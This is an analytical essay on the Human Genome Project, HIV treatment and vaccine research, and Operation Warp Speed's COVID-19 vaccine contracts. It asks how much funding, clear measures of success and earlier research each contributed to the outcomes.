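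Five months later the public project moved its completion date from 2005 to 2003. It also promised a draft by the end of 2001 that would cover at least 90 per cent of the genome with at least 99 per cent accuracy. The leaders of both efforts announced drafts at the White House in June 2000 and published them in February 2001. Celera then stopped sequencing, while the public project continued until it finished in April 2003. The NIH puts the cost at $2.7 billion in 1991 dollars, below the planned $3 billion. Battelle (2011), in a study of the project's economic effects, counts $3.8 billion of federal spending from 1988 to 2003, without adjusting for inflation.

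Many observers credited Celera with the faster schedule. Competition probably helped, but better machines arrived at about the same time, and Celera's parent company sold them to the public laboratories as well. The race also changed what counted as success. The project had aimed for a near-perfect sequence, but its leaders now put a draft of most of the genome into the public domain first. For researchers hunting for genes, a rough sequence in 2001 was more useful than a near-perfect one in 2003.

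The 2003 sequence was complete only by the project's own definition, which covered the part of the genome that contains most genes. About 8 per cent of the genome, mostly highly repetitive DNA, was still missing. An international consortium published a complete sequence in 2022, after new machines made it possible to read much longer stretches of DNA at once. If the project's leaders had insisted on every base, they would have missed their deadline by nearly two decades for a small gain to most users.

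### Who made sequencing cheap

The NIH's genome institute estimates that sequencing one human genome cost about $95 million in September 2001 and about $500 in 2022. If the cost had halved every two years, as the cost of computing power roughly did, it would still have been about $74,000 in 2022. The project's supporters often count this drop among its returns.

There is a strong case that the Human Genome Project caused the early fall in the cost of DNA sequencing. Its laboratories cut the cost from several dollars per base at the start to less than 10 cents, mainly by automating and refining a method that Frederick Sanger had published in 1977. They had a cost target, and they bought enough sequencing machines to make it worthwhile for manufacturers to improve them.

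The steepest fall in sequencing costs began around 2008, five years after the project ended, when laboratories switched to machines that read millions of short DNA fragments at once. Much of the chemistry came from outside the project. One of the leading methods began with two chemists in Cambridge, England, who founded a company with venture capital. The NIH helped with a new grant programme in 2004, which had its own measure of success, sequencing a genome for $1,000. But the Human Genome Project made the new machines more useful by providing a reference sequence. Early versions read only about 30 bases at a time, which was too few to assemble a human genome from scratch but enough to find where each fragment belonged on an existing sequence. Nobody has measured how much later the cheap machines would have come without the project, so crediting it with the entire fall is unjustified.

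### What the count left out

A count of sequenced genes does not show who owns the data. Williams (2013), in *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation*, tested whether ownership mattered. Between 2001 and 2003, Celera used contracts to control the data on genes that it had sequenced but the public project had not. Academics could use the data for free in non-commercial research, but companies had to pay for it and negotiate a licence before selling anything based on it. Celera lost control of each gene's data when the public project also sequenced that gene.

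Celera controlled 1,682 of the 27,882 known genes for some time. By 2009 these genes averaged 1.2 publications on their links to diseases and other traits, compared with 2.1 for other genes sequenced in the same year. About 3 per cent featured in a diagnostic test, compared with 5.4 per cent of the others. Celera's genes might have been less promising, so Williams also checked whether research on a gene increased once Celera lost control of it, and whether genes that Celera held for longer attracted less work. Across these comparisons, Celera's control reduced later research and products by roughly 20 to 30 per cent. The gap lasted for years after the restrictions ended, even though everyone had known they would be gone by 2003.

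Williams points out that the world may still have been better off with Celera. Its restrictions covered about 6 per cent of genes, so if all genes are equally valuable, they reduced later research by between 1 and 2 per cent. If competition from Celera made the whole sequence available even a few months earlier, the gain could easily have exceeded that loss. A government might have had the benefits of both competition and unrestricted data by paying Celera a lump sum to release its data.

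The count was also a poor guide to medical progress. At the White House in 2000, President Clinton said the sequence would "revolutionize the diagnosis, prevention and treatment of most, if not all, human diseases". The sequence was finished early, but most of the medical advances did not come soon after. By 2011, researchers had found about 2,850 genes that underlie rare inherited diseases and about 1,100 places in the genome that affect common ones. Finding a rare disease gene can end years of misdiagnosis. Common diseases such as diabetes mostly depend on many variants with small effects, which are much harder to turn into treatments.

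Two drugs in Battelle's table of medical advances from genomics, Gleevec (imatinib) and the breast cancer drug Herceptin, owe little to the finished sequence. Biologists had identified Gleevec's target by 1990, and US regulators approved Herceptin in 1998, when laboratories had sequenced 6 per cent of the genome. A better example of a return from the project is the gene-editing treatment for sickle-cell disease that British and American regulators approved in late 2023, twenty years after the project ended. The treatment acts on the gene BCL11A, whose role researchers found in 2007 and 2008 by comparing variants across many people's genomes.

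### The claim of $141 for every dollar

Battelle also produced the best-known estimate of the project's return. It reported that the project and the industry around it generated $796 billion in economic output in the United States between 1988 and 2010, or $141 for every federal dollar. President Obama cited the study in his 2013 State of the Union address, according to *Did the human genome project really have a trillion dollar impact?* (2013).

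The estimate comes from an input-output model, which traces how spending passes from one industry to others. Battelle listed companies working in genomics and estimated their sales from the number of people they employed. These sales and the government's spending on genomics came to $265 billion of direct output. The model then added $266 billion for suppliers, and another $266 billion for what all these workers spent on food, housing and other things. Battelle divided the total by the project's cost, $5.6 billion in 2010 dollars.

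In 2011, Drake reported in *What is the Human Genome Worth?* that economists doubted Battelle's figure. The method counts costs as benefits. It adds a scientist's salary to output but does not subtract the value of the work the scientist could have done elsewhere. Any large programme looks profitable by this method, even if it discovers nothing. Battelle also credited the project with the whole genomics industry, though some of it would surely have existed anyway.

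The ratio is inconsistent because the $796 billion includes the effects of federal genomics spending after 2003, but the $5.6 billion excludes that spending. Including it raises the federal cost to $12.8 billion and lowers the ratio from 141 to about 62. Battelle used the larger cost in the same report when it compared federal spending with tax revenue. Counting only direct output lowers the ratio further, to about 21, which still measures output rather than profit or better health.

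A 2013 update raised the total to $965 billion and compared it with $14.5 billion of federal spending (United for Medical Research, 2013). That is about $67 per dollar, less than half the original ratio. Fierce Biotech's *Report stirs debate over the true impact of the genomics revolution* notes that United for Medical Research, which commissioned the update, campaigns for more NIH funding. The foundation of Life Technologies, which sold sequencing machines, paid for the first study.

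Robert Topel, an economist at the University of Chicago, raised a more basic objection. He argued that the return on health research is better health, now and in future, and that effects on jobs or output are beside the point. The blogger Mike the Mad Biologist (2013) quotes this criticism in *The Human Genome Project Is Responsbile for Eleventy Gajillion Dollars* and replies that Battelle set out to measure economic activity. That is true, but the phrase "return on investment" can lead readers to treat the activity as a gain. No estimate of the project's health benefits is nearly as well known, partly because many of those benefits are still to come.

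### Cause of success or sign of readiness

Apollo and the Human Genome Project both had clear measures of success and met their deadlines. Clear measures may be a sign that a problem is already within reach rather than a cause of success, because a government can set a date for a goal only if experts can say roughly what it will take.

The origin of Apollo supports this second explanation. Kennedy chose a Moon landing partly because his advisers thought NASA could achieve it. In April 1961, after the Soviet Union put the first man in orbit, he asked his vice-president to find a space project in which the United States could beat the Soviet Union. Von Braun advised that the United States had an excellent chance of landing a crew on the Moon first, because the Soviet Union would also need a much larger rocket than it had. Two years earlier, an engineer at Langley had reached a similar view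 because he expected the Soviet Union to win a race to build a space station.

But neither problem was close to being solved when the money arrived. Gilruth was aghast at the Moon deadline, and the genome project's planners needed sequencing to become far cheaper before they could finish. Unlike the War on Cancer, both programmes had a working principle and a list of remaining problems. The NCI's goal of halving the cancer death rate by 2000 was as easy to check as theirs, but the institute missed it by a wide margin.

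The best evidence that clear measures of success have an effect of their own comes from particular decisions. NASA rejected direct ascent because of the deadline, and Mueller saved perhaps a year by asking which test flights would answer an important question. The genome laboratories published a draft early because they had a rival and a count that everyone could compare. In each case the measure helped people who already had a workable method use it faster, probably saving months or a few years.

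A programme can have a detailed list of interim tests and still not be ready. The flow charts of the cancer virus programme looked much like the steps to the Moon, but the two programmes differed in their first step. When Kennedy proposed the Moon landing, a rocket had already carried a man into orbit and he had returned safely, whereas the National Cancer Institute's planners were still looking for the virus that their vaccine was meant to stop.

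## One surge with two targets: HIV treatment and the HIV vaccine

Thanks to the search for a human leukaemia virus, laboratories could already grow and study retroviruses, which copy their genes into the DNA of the cells they infect. In 1983 and 1984, French and American scientists traced a new disease, AIDS, to a retrovirus now called HIV. Governments then funded work on both a treatment and a vaccine. Doctors had an effective treatment by 1996, but thirty years later no country has licensed a vaccine. Because both efforts targeted the same virus and involved many of the same agencies, they are easier to compare than Apollo and the War on Cancer.

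### The growth of the AIDS budget

NIH spending on AIDS rose about 78-fold, from $3.4 million in fiscal year 1982 to $260.9 million in 1987 (Smith and Sverdloff, 1988, *Federal Funding for AIDS Research and Education*). During that rise, a committee of the National Academy of Sciences and the Institute of Medicine asked the government to quadruple research funding to $1 billion a year. The committee also criticised the NIH for recruiting too few university researchers (Mcdonald, *AIDS Funding Outlook Hazy*). NIH spending on AIDS passed $1 billion in 1992 and reached $1.4 billion in 1996.

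AIDS received less than 0.1 per cent of the NIH budget in 1982 and 9.8 per cent in 1990, according to the Institute of Medicine's *The AIDS Research Program of the National Institutes of Health* (1991). It accounted for less than a fifth of the budget's growth over the 1980s, but more than two-fifths of the growth after adjusting for the rising cost of research. AIDS's share of the budget reached 12 per cent in 1998. Johnson's *AIDS Funding for Federal Government Programs* (1998) describes a heated dispute in Congress over whether media attention was steering money towards AIDS and breast cancer.

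Only a small part of this money was for a vaccine. *Funding support lacking in search for HIV vaccine* puts the vaccine's share at less than 10 per cent of NIH spending on AIDS. By 1999 the NIH was spending about $194 million a year on vaccine research, according to the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID), the part of the NIH that funds most AIDS research. This was about 11 per cent of the NIH's AIDS spending.

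### AZT and the Concorde trial

The first HIV treatment, AZT, was originally made as a possible cancer drug. Jerome Horwitz, a chemist in Detroit, made it in 1964 with money from the NCI, but it failed in mice with leukaemia. AZT resembles a building block of DNA. HIV copies its genes with an enzyme called reverse transcriptase, which two groups of biologists had discovered in other retroviruses in 1970. When the enzyme adds AZT to the growing copy, the copying stops. In February 1985 NCI scientists found that AZT, which the company Burroughs Wellcome had sent them, blocked HIV in human cells.

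The company then tested AZT in 282 patients with AIDS or severe symptoms of HIV infection. By September 1986, 19 of the 137 patients on a placebo had died, compared with one of the 145 on AZT, and the organisers stopped the trial. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved AZT in March 1987, 25 months after the first laboratory result.

Doctors hoped that AZT would work better if people took it before they became ill. The Concorde trial tested this in 1,749 people with HIV but no symptoms in Britain, Ireland and France. Half took AZT immediately, while the rest waited until their health declined. After three years, 92 per cent of the early group and 94 per cent of the late group were alive, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

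The early group did have higher counts of CD4 cells, the immune cells that HIV destroys. Researchers had been using the CD4 count as a surrogate endpoint, a laboratory measurement that stands in for an outcome that takes longer to observe, such as death. The FDA had approved a second drug, didanosine, in 1991 partly because it raised this count. Concorde showed that a drug could raise the count without helping patients live longer, even though a low count predicts illness.

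### Protease inhibitors and viral load

HIV makes many of its proteins as long chains, which an enzyme called protease cuts into working parts. In 1988 scientists at the drug company Merck showed that HIV with a disabled protease could not infect cells. Merck and NCI groups worked out the enzyme's three-dimensional structure in 1989, which let chemists design molecules to fit its active site. Several companies had already worked on inhibitors of renin, a related human enzyme that affects blood pressure.

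At about the same time, new tests provided a better surrogate endpoint by measuring viral load, the amount of HIV's genetic material in the blood. In January 1995 two American groups reported that when they gave patients new drugs, viral load halved about every two days. This meant the virus had to be multiplying very quickly to keep its level steady without treatment.

This explained why single drugs failed. As a rough illustration, suppose HIV infects 100 million new cells a day and any particular mutation appears once in 100,000 copies. If one mutation is enough to defeat one drug, about 1,000 resistant viruses appear every day. A virus with mutations against two drugs would appear about once every 100 days, and one with mutations against three about once every 27,000 years. Adding drugs one at a time can let the virus develop these mutations in sequence, so it is better to start all three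 together.

Viral load also predicted illness. In a study that followed 180 American men with HIV for more than ten years, 8 per cent of the men in the quarter with the lowest viral load developed AIDS within five years, compared with 62 per cent in the quarter with the highest. The next step was to show that lowering viral load with drugs prevented illness and death. The table lists the main trials of drug combinations by the year of their first results.

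| Trial | Participants | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delta, 1995 | 3,207 | AZT alone, or with didanosine or zalcitabine | Among people new to AZT, deaths were 42% lower with didanosine and 32% lower with zalcitabine |
| ACTG 175, 1995 | 2,467 | AZT alone, didanosine alone, or AZT with didanosine or zalcitabine | Large fall in CD4 count, AIDS or death: 32% on AZT alone, 18–22% in the other groups |
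| Ritonavir trial, 1996 | 1,090 | Ritonavir, a protease inhibitor, or placebo added to existing treatment | AIDS or death: 22% with ritonavir, 38% with placebo |
| Merck 035, 1996 | 97 | Indinavir, a protease inhibitor; AZT and lamivudine; or all three | Very low viral load after 24 weeks: 43%, 0% and 90% |
| ACTG 320, 1997 | 1,156 | AZT and lamivudine, with or without indinavir | AIDS or death: 6% with indinavir, 11% without |

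Merck 035 produced a clear result in 24 weeks with fewer than 100 people because it measured viral load. ACTG 320 then confirmed that a similar drug combination prevented illness and death. Regulators could then approve new HIV drugs based on viral load, without waiting for enough deaths to compare treatments.

The FDA approved the first three protease inhibitors between December 1995 and March 1996. Deaths from HIV in the United States fell 62 per cent, from 43,115 in 1995 to 16,516 in 1997. Some of the decline came from two-drug combinations, better prevention of secondary infections, and fewer people catching HIV in earlier years. But fewer new infections cannot explain why the annual death rate among 1,255 Americans with advanced disease fell from 29.4 to 8.8 per 100 people between early 1995 and mid-1997.

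### Where the treatment came from

Earlier work on retroviruses probably saved the most time. If AIDS had appeared in 1961 instead of 1981, nobody would have known about reverse transcriptase or how to grow human T cells, the immune cells in which HIV multiplies. Scientists discovered the enzyme and learned to grow the cells in the 1970s, partly with money from the War on Cancer.

Drug companies designed the protease inhibitors and worked out how to manufacture them. Public money paid for the NCI's early tests of AZT, some of the work on protease's structure, and the trial networks that ran ACTG 175 and ACTG 320. British and French public agencies supported the Delta trial. Nobody can say how much later the treatment would have come without the surge in NIH funding, because companies also expected large sales of a drug that patients would take for life.

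Patients changed the rules for trials and drug approval. The activist group ACT UP protested at the FDA in 1988 and the NIH in 1990, according to the Daily Maverick's *The HIV casualties of Trump's war on science* (2025). The FDA began to let patients take promising drugs outside trials, and in 1992 it formally allowed earlier approvals based on surrogate endpoints. Activists also joined the committees that planned NIH trials. *AIDS Research at the NIH* (1992), by the activist Treatment Action Group, reviewed an $800 million programme with 2,625 outside grants and contracts. The following year, Congress put the NIH's Office of AIDS Research in charge of planning and evaluating the programme.

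Faster approval gave patients drugs sooner, but with less evidence about whether they worked. In 1994, after the Concorde trial, the Treatment Action Group asked the FDA to require a larger trial of saquinavir, the first protease inhibitor, before approving it. Other activists objected that more people would die because of the delay.

### Eight vaccine trials

When the US health secretary, Margaret Heckler, announced the cause of AIDS in April 1984, she hoped to have a vaccine ready for testing in about two years. In 1997 President Clinton set a goal of developing one within a decade, which he compared to Kennedy's promise to reach the Moon, but the deadline passed without a vaccine. The government founded a research centre to pursue the goal, but AVAC (1998), an advocacy group for HIV prevention, complained that the NIH had taken a year to hire a director.

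The eight large efficacy trials in the table enrolled nearly 42,000 people in total.

| Trial | Years | Participants | Place | Infections, vaccine versus placebo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIDSVAX (VAX004) | 1998–2003 | 5,403 | North America, Netherlands | 6.7% versus 7.0% |
| AIDSVAX (VAX003) | 1999–2003 | 2,546 | Thailand | 106 versus 105 |
| STEP | 2004–2007 | 3,000 | Americas, Australia | 49 versus 33 among men |
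| RV144 | 2003–2009 | 16,402 | Thailand | 51 versus 74 |
| HVTN 505 | 2009–2013 | 2,504 | United States | 27 versus 21 |
| HVTN 702 | 2016–2020 | 5,404 | South Africa | 138 versus 133 |
| Imbokodo | 2017–2021 | 2,636 | Southern Africa | 14% lower rate, possibly chance |
| Mosaico | 2019–2023 | 3,900 | Europe, Americas | No difference |

AIDSVAX used a protein from the surface of HIV to stimulate antibodies. After it failed, researchers turned their attention to T cells, which kill infected cells. The STEP vaccine used a modified cold virus to carry HIV genes into the body. Vaccinated men who were uncircumcised or already had antibodies to that cold virus became infected more often than men on placebo. HVTN 505 combined a similar virus with a DNA vaccine. It neither prevented infection nor lowered viral load in people who became infected, according to The Pharma Letter's *US NIH unit halts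 most advanced HIV vaccine study on poor results*.

Only RV144 gave any sign of protection. It tested AIDSVAX in combination with another vaccine, and 22 scientists had argued in 2004 that the trial was poorly justified. Vaccinated people had 31 per cent fewer infections, which was barely statistically significant. Among people who received every dose on schedule, the reduction was 26 per cent, which could easily have been chance. HVTN 702 tested a version of the combination adapted to South African strains and found no benefit.

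The vaccines in these trials differed in design, but none reliably produced antibodies that work against most strains of HIV. Without such antibodies, trying more designs could not help much.

### Why infection gives no model of protection

Most people who catch measles or COVID-19 recover and keep at least some immunity. Vaccine designers can study survivors to learn which immune response protects them, then try to produce the same response safely. But almost nobody clears HIV without treatment, and people who already have the virus can catch a second strain. Many vaccines work by preventing illness after a virus has entered the body. HIV copies its genes into long-lived cells within days of infection, so an HIV vaccine may have to stop the virus almost completely before then.

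aidsmap's *Scientists are developing on-target HIV vaccines to avoid unhelpful immune responses* (2026) describes another obstacle. The immune system tends to target the most conspicuous parts of HIV, and these vary so much between viruses that antibodies against them work on few other strains. Some people do develop antibodies against many strains, usually after years of infection, but by then the virus in their own bodies has mutated to escape them.

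Researchers have no agreed surrogate endpoint for an HIV vaccine because there are so few examples of protection. Tests in monkeys have been misleading. The vaccine design behind Imbokodo and Mosaico protected two-thirds of monkeys from a related virus, but it failed in people. In RV144, vaccinated people with more antibodies to one region of the virus's surface were less likely to become infected, which suggested that these antibodies might predict protection. The vaccine in HVTN 702 produced weaker responses of that kind, so its failure did not show whether they do.

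Researchers therefore have to count infections, which takes far more people than measuring viral load. If 3 per cent of unvaccinated people catch HIV each year, a two-year trial needs about 750 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a vaccine that halves the risk. A trial with the same chance of detecting the difference in viral load between indinavir alone and the three-drug combination in Merck 035 needs fewer than 20 people in each group.

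The best candidate for a surrogate endpoint is a laboratory test of how well antibodies neutralise HIV. In two trials, whose results were published in 2021, about 4,600 people received infusions of a single antibody or a placebo. The antibody did not reduce infections overall, but it reduced infections with the strains most sensitive to it by about 75 per cent, which suggests that the test can predict protection. No vaccine has yet produced enough of these antibodies in people to test the idea.

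### Treatment and vaccine research since 2012

Drugs developed for treatment have since become the best medical protection against infection. In 2012 the FDA approved a daily pill to prevent HIV. In June 2025 it approved lenacapavir, a twice-yearly injection, for the same purpose. Lenacapavir disrupts the protein shell around the virus's genes, and its maker, Gilead, drew on years of publicly funded research into the shell's structure. In a trial of young women in South Africa and Uganda, none of the 2,134 who received the injections became infected, compared with 16 of the 1,068 given an established daily pill. In a second trial, mostly of men who have sex with men, two of 2,179 people on lenacapavir became infected.

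An estimated 41 million people were living with HIV in 2025, according to the NIH Office of AIDS Research's *FY 2027 NIH HIV/AIDS Professional Judgment Budget*. Lenacapavir could prevent many new cases, but people have to keep getting injections for as long as they are at risk, whereas a good vaccine might protect them for years. It also makes vaccines harder to test, because researchers have to offer trial participants effective prevention. If the drug lowered the infection rate in the example above from 3 to 0.5 per cent a year, each group would need about 4,700 people instead of 750.

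The US government has cut vaccine research. In 2025 the NIH ended a $258 million programme central to the search for a vaccine, according to NDTV Profit's *HIV, TB Vaccine Research In Limbo As Trump Administration Delays Funding Renewals*. The NIH's director, Jay Bhattacharya, has favoured spending on existing tools such as lenacapavir. The BRILLIANT Consortium, a group of African researchers, lost a $45 million US grant just before enrolling the first volunteers in its trial, which later won a reprieve (NPR's *The near death -- and last-minute reprieve -- of a trial* (2026)).

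The overall HIV budget has been more stable. The NIH had $3.29 billion for HIV research in both 2025 and 2026, about 7 per cent of its total budget, although the administration had asked to cut the 2026 figure to $1.91 billion. The administration has requested $2.69 billion for 2027. The NIH Office of AIDS Research's *Congressional Justification FY 2027* (2026) would raise spending on putting existing findings into practice from $258 million in 2025 to $460 million, and would cut spending on developing and testing new interventions by 38 per cent. Its listed priorities include a cure but not a vaccine.

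In October 2026 the NIH told researchers to delay new HIV studies that could not finish before the trial networks' grants expire in November 2027. It had also delayed the notices inviting applications for the next round of grants. *Ensuring the future of clinical trials networks* (Hull, 2026) reports that the NIH had published the notices by 20 November.

### Money or difficulty

Treatment research received more money than vaccine research in the years when treatment advanced most. Companies also had less reason to invest in a vaccine, since most people who needed one lived in poor countries and would take only a few doses. More money in the 1980s and 1990s might have brought vaccine research to its present state years earlier. The imbalance is hard to measure, though, because basic research on HIV served both goals.

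But a lack of money cannot explain the whole difference. Worldwide spending on HIV vaccine research peaked at about $960 million in 2007. Adjusted for inflation, this was about twice what the NIH had spent on all AIDS research in 1987, the year the FDA approved AZT. Spending stayed high for more than a decade, but the large trials that followed failed. Treatment researchers had already identified enzymes to block and could soon see in a patient's blood whether a drug was working. Vaccine researchers had neither an example of natural protection to copy nor a reliable early test of whether a vaccine would work.

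The comparison cannot show how much each of these differences mattered. A fair test would have required equal funding for both efforts at the same time, and even then the vaccine might have been the harder problem. The comparison does suggest that some of the money for large vaccine trials would have been better spent on learning which immune responses protect people and how to produce them.

Some researchers now use a series of vaccines to guide immune cells step by step towards making antibodies that work against many strains of HIV. In an early trial of the first step, published in 2022, 35 of 36 vaccinated volunteers produced the immune cells that the designers wanted. Such trials need only a few dozen people and can produce results within months. Researchers still have to show that the later steps can lead those cells to produce protective antibodies.

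## Paying for production before the result is known: COVID-19 vaccines

Researchers who began work on a COVID-19 vaccine in January 2020 could soon study people who had recovered from the disease, which HIV researchers cannot do. Earlier work on related coronaviruses had also shown which part of the virus to target. But the fastest vaccine developed until then had taken about four years. Governments spent most of their money on shortening that time, largely by paying for doses before anyone knew whether the vaccines would work.

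### Which steps can overlap

Vaccine developers normally choose a candidate, test it in cells and animals, and then run three phases of human trials. Phase 1 checks safety in fewer than 100 healthy volunteers. Phase 2 looks for side effects and an immune response in dozens to hundreds of people, and phase 3 tests whether the vaccine prevents disease in a much larger group. Regulators then review the results before the company expands production.

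This order exists partly to limit financial risk, two companies told the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress. GAO's *Operation Warp Speed* (2021) explains that each step is costly and shows whether the next is likely to succeed. If a government agrees to bear the losses, companies can overlap many of the steps. All the companies that had reached phase 3 by January 2021 started it before completing phase 1. One company reviewed its data in three weeks before moving to phase 3, instead of its usual six months. Another skipped separate animal safety tests because it had more than ten earlier studies of vaccines made in the same way. Companies also began large-scale manufacturing during the trials.

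Some waiting was unavoidable. As in the HIV vaccine trials, researchers had to wait for enough participants to catch the disease. Pfizer's trial of about 44,000 people relied on 170 cases, 162 of them in the placebo group. More money could have shortened this wait, since recruiting twice as many volunteers would have produced those cases in roughly half the time. The high infection rate in late 2020 also shortened it. Money could not shorten the other wait, because the FDA wanted about two months of safety data after the last dose before it would grant an emergency authorisation, which allows temporary use of an unlicensed vaccine.

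### Six companies and three types of vaccine

The US government announced Operation Warp Speed on 15 May 2020. The programme, a partnership between the Department of Defense and the Department of Health and Human Services, aimed to produce 300 million doses, with the first available by January 2021. It had committed about $13 billion by the end of 2020 and at least $20 billion by mid-March 2021.

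Most of the money went through the Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA), a small agency that helps companies develop and manufacture medicines for emergencies. *Crisis Innovation Policy from World War II to COVID-19* (Gross and Sampat, 2021) reports that BARDA's COVID-19 contracts reached $26.5 billion, about three-quarters of that for vaccines. The NIH, a far larger agency before the pandemic, spent roughly $4 billion.

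Officials chose candidates that had promising early data, could enter phase 3 trials between July and November 2020, and could be produced at a scale of 100 million doses by mid-2021. They also spread the money across different types of vaccine, as the Manhattan Project had funded several methods of making bomb material. All six vaccines taught the immune system to recognise the spike, the protein that the coronavirus uses to enter cells. Messenger RNA (mRNA) vaccines use tiny droplets of fat to deliver genetic instructions for making the spike. Viral-vector vaccines deliver the instructions in a harmless cold virus, while protein vaccines contain the spike itself. Only the protein type had a track record in vaccines licensed in the United States.

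The table combines the production awards listed in GAO's *COVID-19* (2021) with what later happened to each vaccine. Some companies also received separate awards for development.

| Company | Type | Award for 100 million doses | US emergency authorisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pfizer and BioNTech | mRNA | $1.95 billion | 11 December 2020 |
| Moderna | mRNA | $1.2 billion | 18 December 2020 |
| Janssen | Viral vector | $1 billion | 27 February 2021 |
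| AstraZeneca | Viral vector | $1.2 billion | None, though many other countries used it |
| Novavax | Protein | $1.6 billion | July 2022 |
| Sanofi and GSK | Protein | $1.8 billion | None; European approval in November 2022 |

Sanofi and GSK had to reformulate their vaccine after it produced a weak immune response in older people, and Novavax had trouble manufacturing its vaccine consistently. In 2022 the FDA restricted Janssen's vaccine because of a rare clotting disorder. Merck dropped two candidates in January 2021 because they produced weak immune responses. The University of Queensland in Australia abandoned its candidate because it caused false positives on volunteers' HIV tests.

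### From the sequence to the first authorisation

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 January 2020 | Chinese researchers' genetic sequence of the virus becomes public |
| 13 January | Moderna and the NIH settle the design of their vaccine |
| 16 March | The first volunteer receives Moderna's vaccine |
| 15 May | The US government announces Operation Warp Speed |
| 27 July | Moderna and Pfizer begin phase 3 trials |
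| 9 November | Pfizer announces that its vaccine works |
| 2 December | Britain authorises Pfizer's vaccine |
| 11 December | The United States authorises it |

Britain authorised a vaccine 326 days after the virus's sequence appeared. Russia and China had approved vaccines earlier, but without phase 3 results. Moderna designed its vaccine in two days, so having more scientists work on design in 2020 could hardly have produced a vaccine sooner. Nearly all the remaining time went on testing and manufacturing, which governments could speed up with money.

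### Who carried the risk

An advance purchase is a contract to buy a product before anyone has shown that it works. Pfizer's contract left most of the risk with the company. The government agreed to pay $19.50 a dose, but only after authorisation and as the doses arrived, so it would have owed nothing if the vaccine had failed.

Moderna, which had never sold a product, received more help. In April 2020 the government awarded it $430 million for trials and other development. A second contract, in August, paid $12.25 a dose for 100 million doses, in instalments as Moderna met milestones, whether or not the vaccine had authorisation. Moderna could earn another $3 a dose if it won authorisation by the end of January 2021, which it did. The government also held options to buy up to 400 million more doses at $16.50 each. The other four companies also received payments before authorisation.

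Economists call this kind of early support "push" funding and a promise to buy the finished product "pull" funding. In *Preparing for a Pandemic*, Ahuja, Athey and colleagues (2021) recommend that buyers who want speed pay for manufacturing capacity directly and bear most of the risk of failure, while keeping some reward for fast delivery. Moderna's contract roughly fits this advice.

Pfizer finished first without taking development money from Operation Warp Speed, which complicates the case for push funding. However, Pfizer could afford to build capacity itself, and the German government had promised its partner BioNTech up to €375 million. The American order removed the fear that nobody would buy the vaccine, but Pfizer would probably have finished its trial at about the same time without it. The programme probably did more to speed up Moderna's vaccine and to increase the number of doses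 available in early 2021.

Even with the money in place, production started slowly. By the end of January 2021, Pfizer and Moderna had released 63.7 million doses, about a third of what they were due to deliver by the end of March. One factory waited four to 12 weeks for supplies that used to arrive within a week, and the government asked the military to lend 16 people for quality control at two sites. Production then accelerated, and by 29 March the total for the three authorised vaccines had reached 226 million doses.

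Rival vaccines could also be vulnerable to problems at the same supplier. AstraZeneca and Janssen both relied on Emergent BioSolutions to make the active ingredient for the US market. In early 2021, Emergent's Baltimore factory contaminated a batch of Janssen's vaccine with material from AstraZeneca's, ruining enough for up to 15 million doses.

### Decades of earlier research

Lalani, Nagar and colleagues (2023), in *US public investment in development of mRNA covid-19 vaccines*, estimated how much the US government had spent on these vaccines. They identified four essential inventions and 205 researchers connected to them, then traced the researchers' papers to public grants. They counted a grant as directly related only if its summary was about one of the inventions.

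| Use of money, in 2022 dollars | Amount |
|---|---|
| Research and development, 1985–2019 | $337 million |
| Clinical trials, January 2020 to March 2022 | $2.2 billion |
| Manufacturing and basic science, same period | $108 million |
| Buying vaccines, same period | $29.2 billion |
| Total | $31.9 billion |

Research before the pandemic accounts for only about 1 per cent of the total, but the vaccines depended on it. One of the four inventions was the lipid nanoparticle, a fatty droplet that protects mRNA and carries it into cells. Pieter Cullis and colleagues in Canada did much of the work on it, largely with Canadian public money. Another invention was a way to stop the immune system from reacting violently to laboratory-made mRNA. Katalin Karikó and Drew Weissman achieved this in 2005 by changing one of the mRNA's chemical building blocks.

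The stabilised spike came from research on other viruses. The spike changes shape as the virus enters a cell, and antibodies work best if they recognise its earlier shape. In 2013 researchers found this was true of a similar protein on respiratory syncytial virus, a common cause of lung infections in babies. By 2016 they had mapped the earlier shape of the spike on a human coronavirus, and they learned to hold it in that shape with two small changes to the protein. Barney Graham, who led much of this work, was at the NIH's HIV vaccine research centre, so the stabilised spike was partly a by-product of the search for an HIV vaccine.

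The last invention was a way to use all this in a vaccine for people. Researchers tested an mRNA vaccine in mice in 1993, and the first human trial, of a rabies vaccine, began in 2013. In *Nurturing Deep Tech to Solve Social Problems*, Okuyama (2022) compares BioNTech and Moderna with a Japanese company that developed its mRNA vaccine more slowly, and attributes much of the difference in speed to the first two companies' years of laboratory and clinical work on other diseases. The vaccine's design mattered too. CureVac, the German company that made the rabies vaccine, used mRNA without Karikó and Weissman's change, and its COVID-19 vaccine was only 48 per cent effective, compared with about 95 per cent for Pfizer's and Moderna's. CureVac also used a lower dose and faced newer variants, so the chemistry may explain only part of the gap.

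Getting the science ready cost more than the $337 million, which excludes private investment, other countries' funding, and 603 indirectly related NIH grants worth $5.9 billion. A government that had waited until 2020 to fund this research could not have achieved the same result, however much it spent.

### What a month was worth

A company has little reason to build a factory before it has trial results. By waiting, it avoids paying for a factory it may never use, and governments will probably buy the same doses at the same price a few months later. The delay mostly harms people who become ill or lose work in the meantime. Governments paid between $4 and $60 for all the doses one person needs, far less than the vaccines were worth to society.

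Castillo, Ahuja and colleagues (2021), in *Market design to accelerate COVID-19 vaccine supply*, argue that production capacity determines how quickly the world can be vaccinated. Vaccinating 70 per cent of the world, about 5.5 billion people, would take 33 months at 2 billion courses a year and 22 months at 3 billion.

The team valued an annual capacity of 3 billion courses at $17.4 trillion, or an average of $5,800 a course, according to Marginal Revolution's *Bigger Is Better When It Comes to Vaccine Production* (2021). In Marginal Revolution's *Market Design to Accelerate Vaccine Supply* (2021), one of the team's members puts the value of going from 2 to 3 billion courses at $2.4 trillion, or $2,400 a course, which implies an average of $7,500 for the first 2 billion. In its slides, *Market design to accelerate COVID-19 vaccine supply* (2021), the team values additional capacity at $600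 to $1,000 a course. Returns clearly diminished as capacity grew, but even $600 was ten times the highest price.

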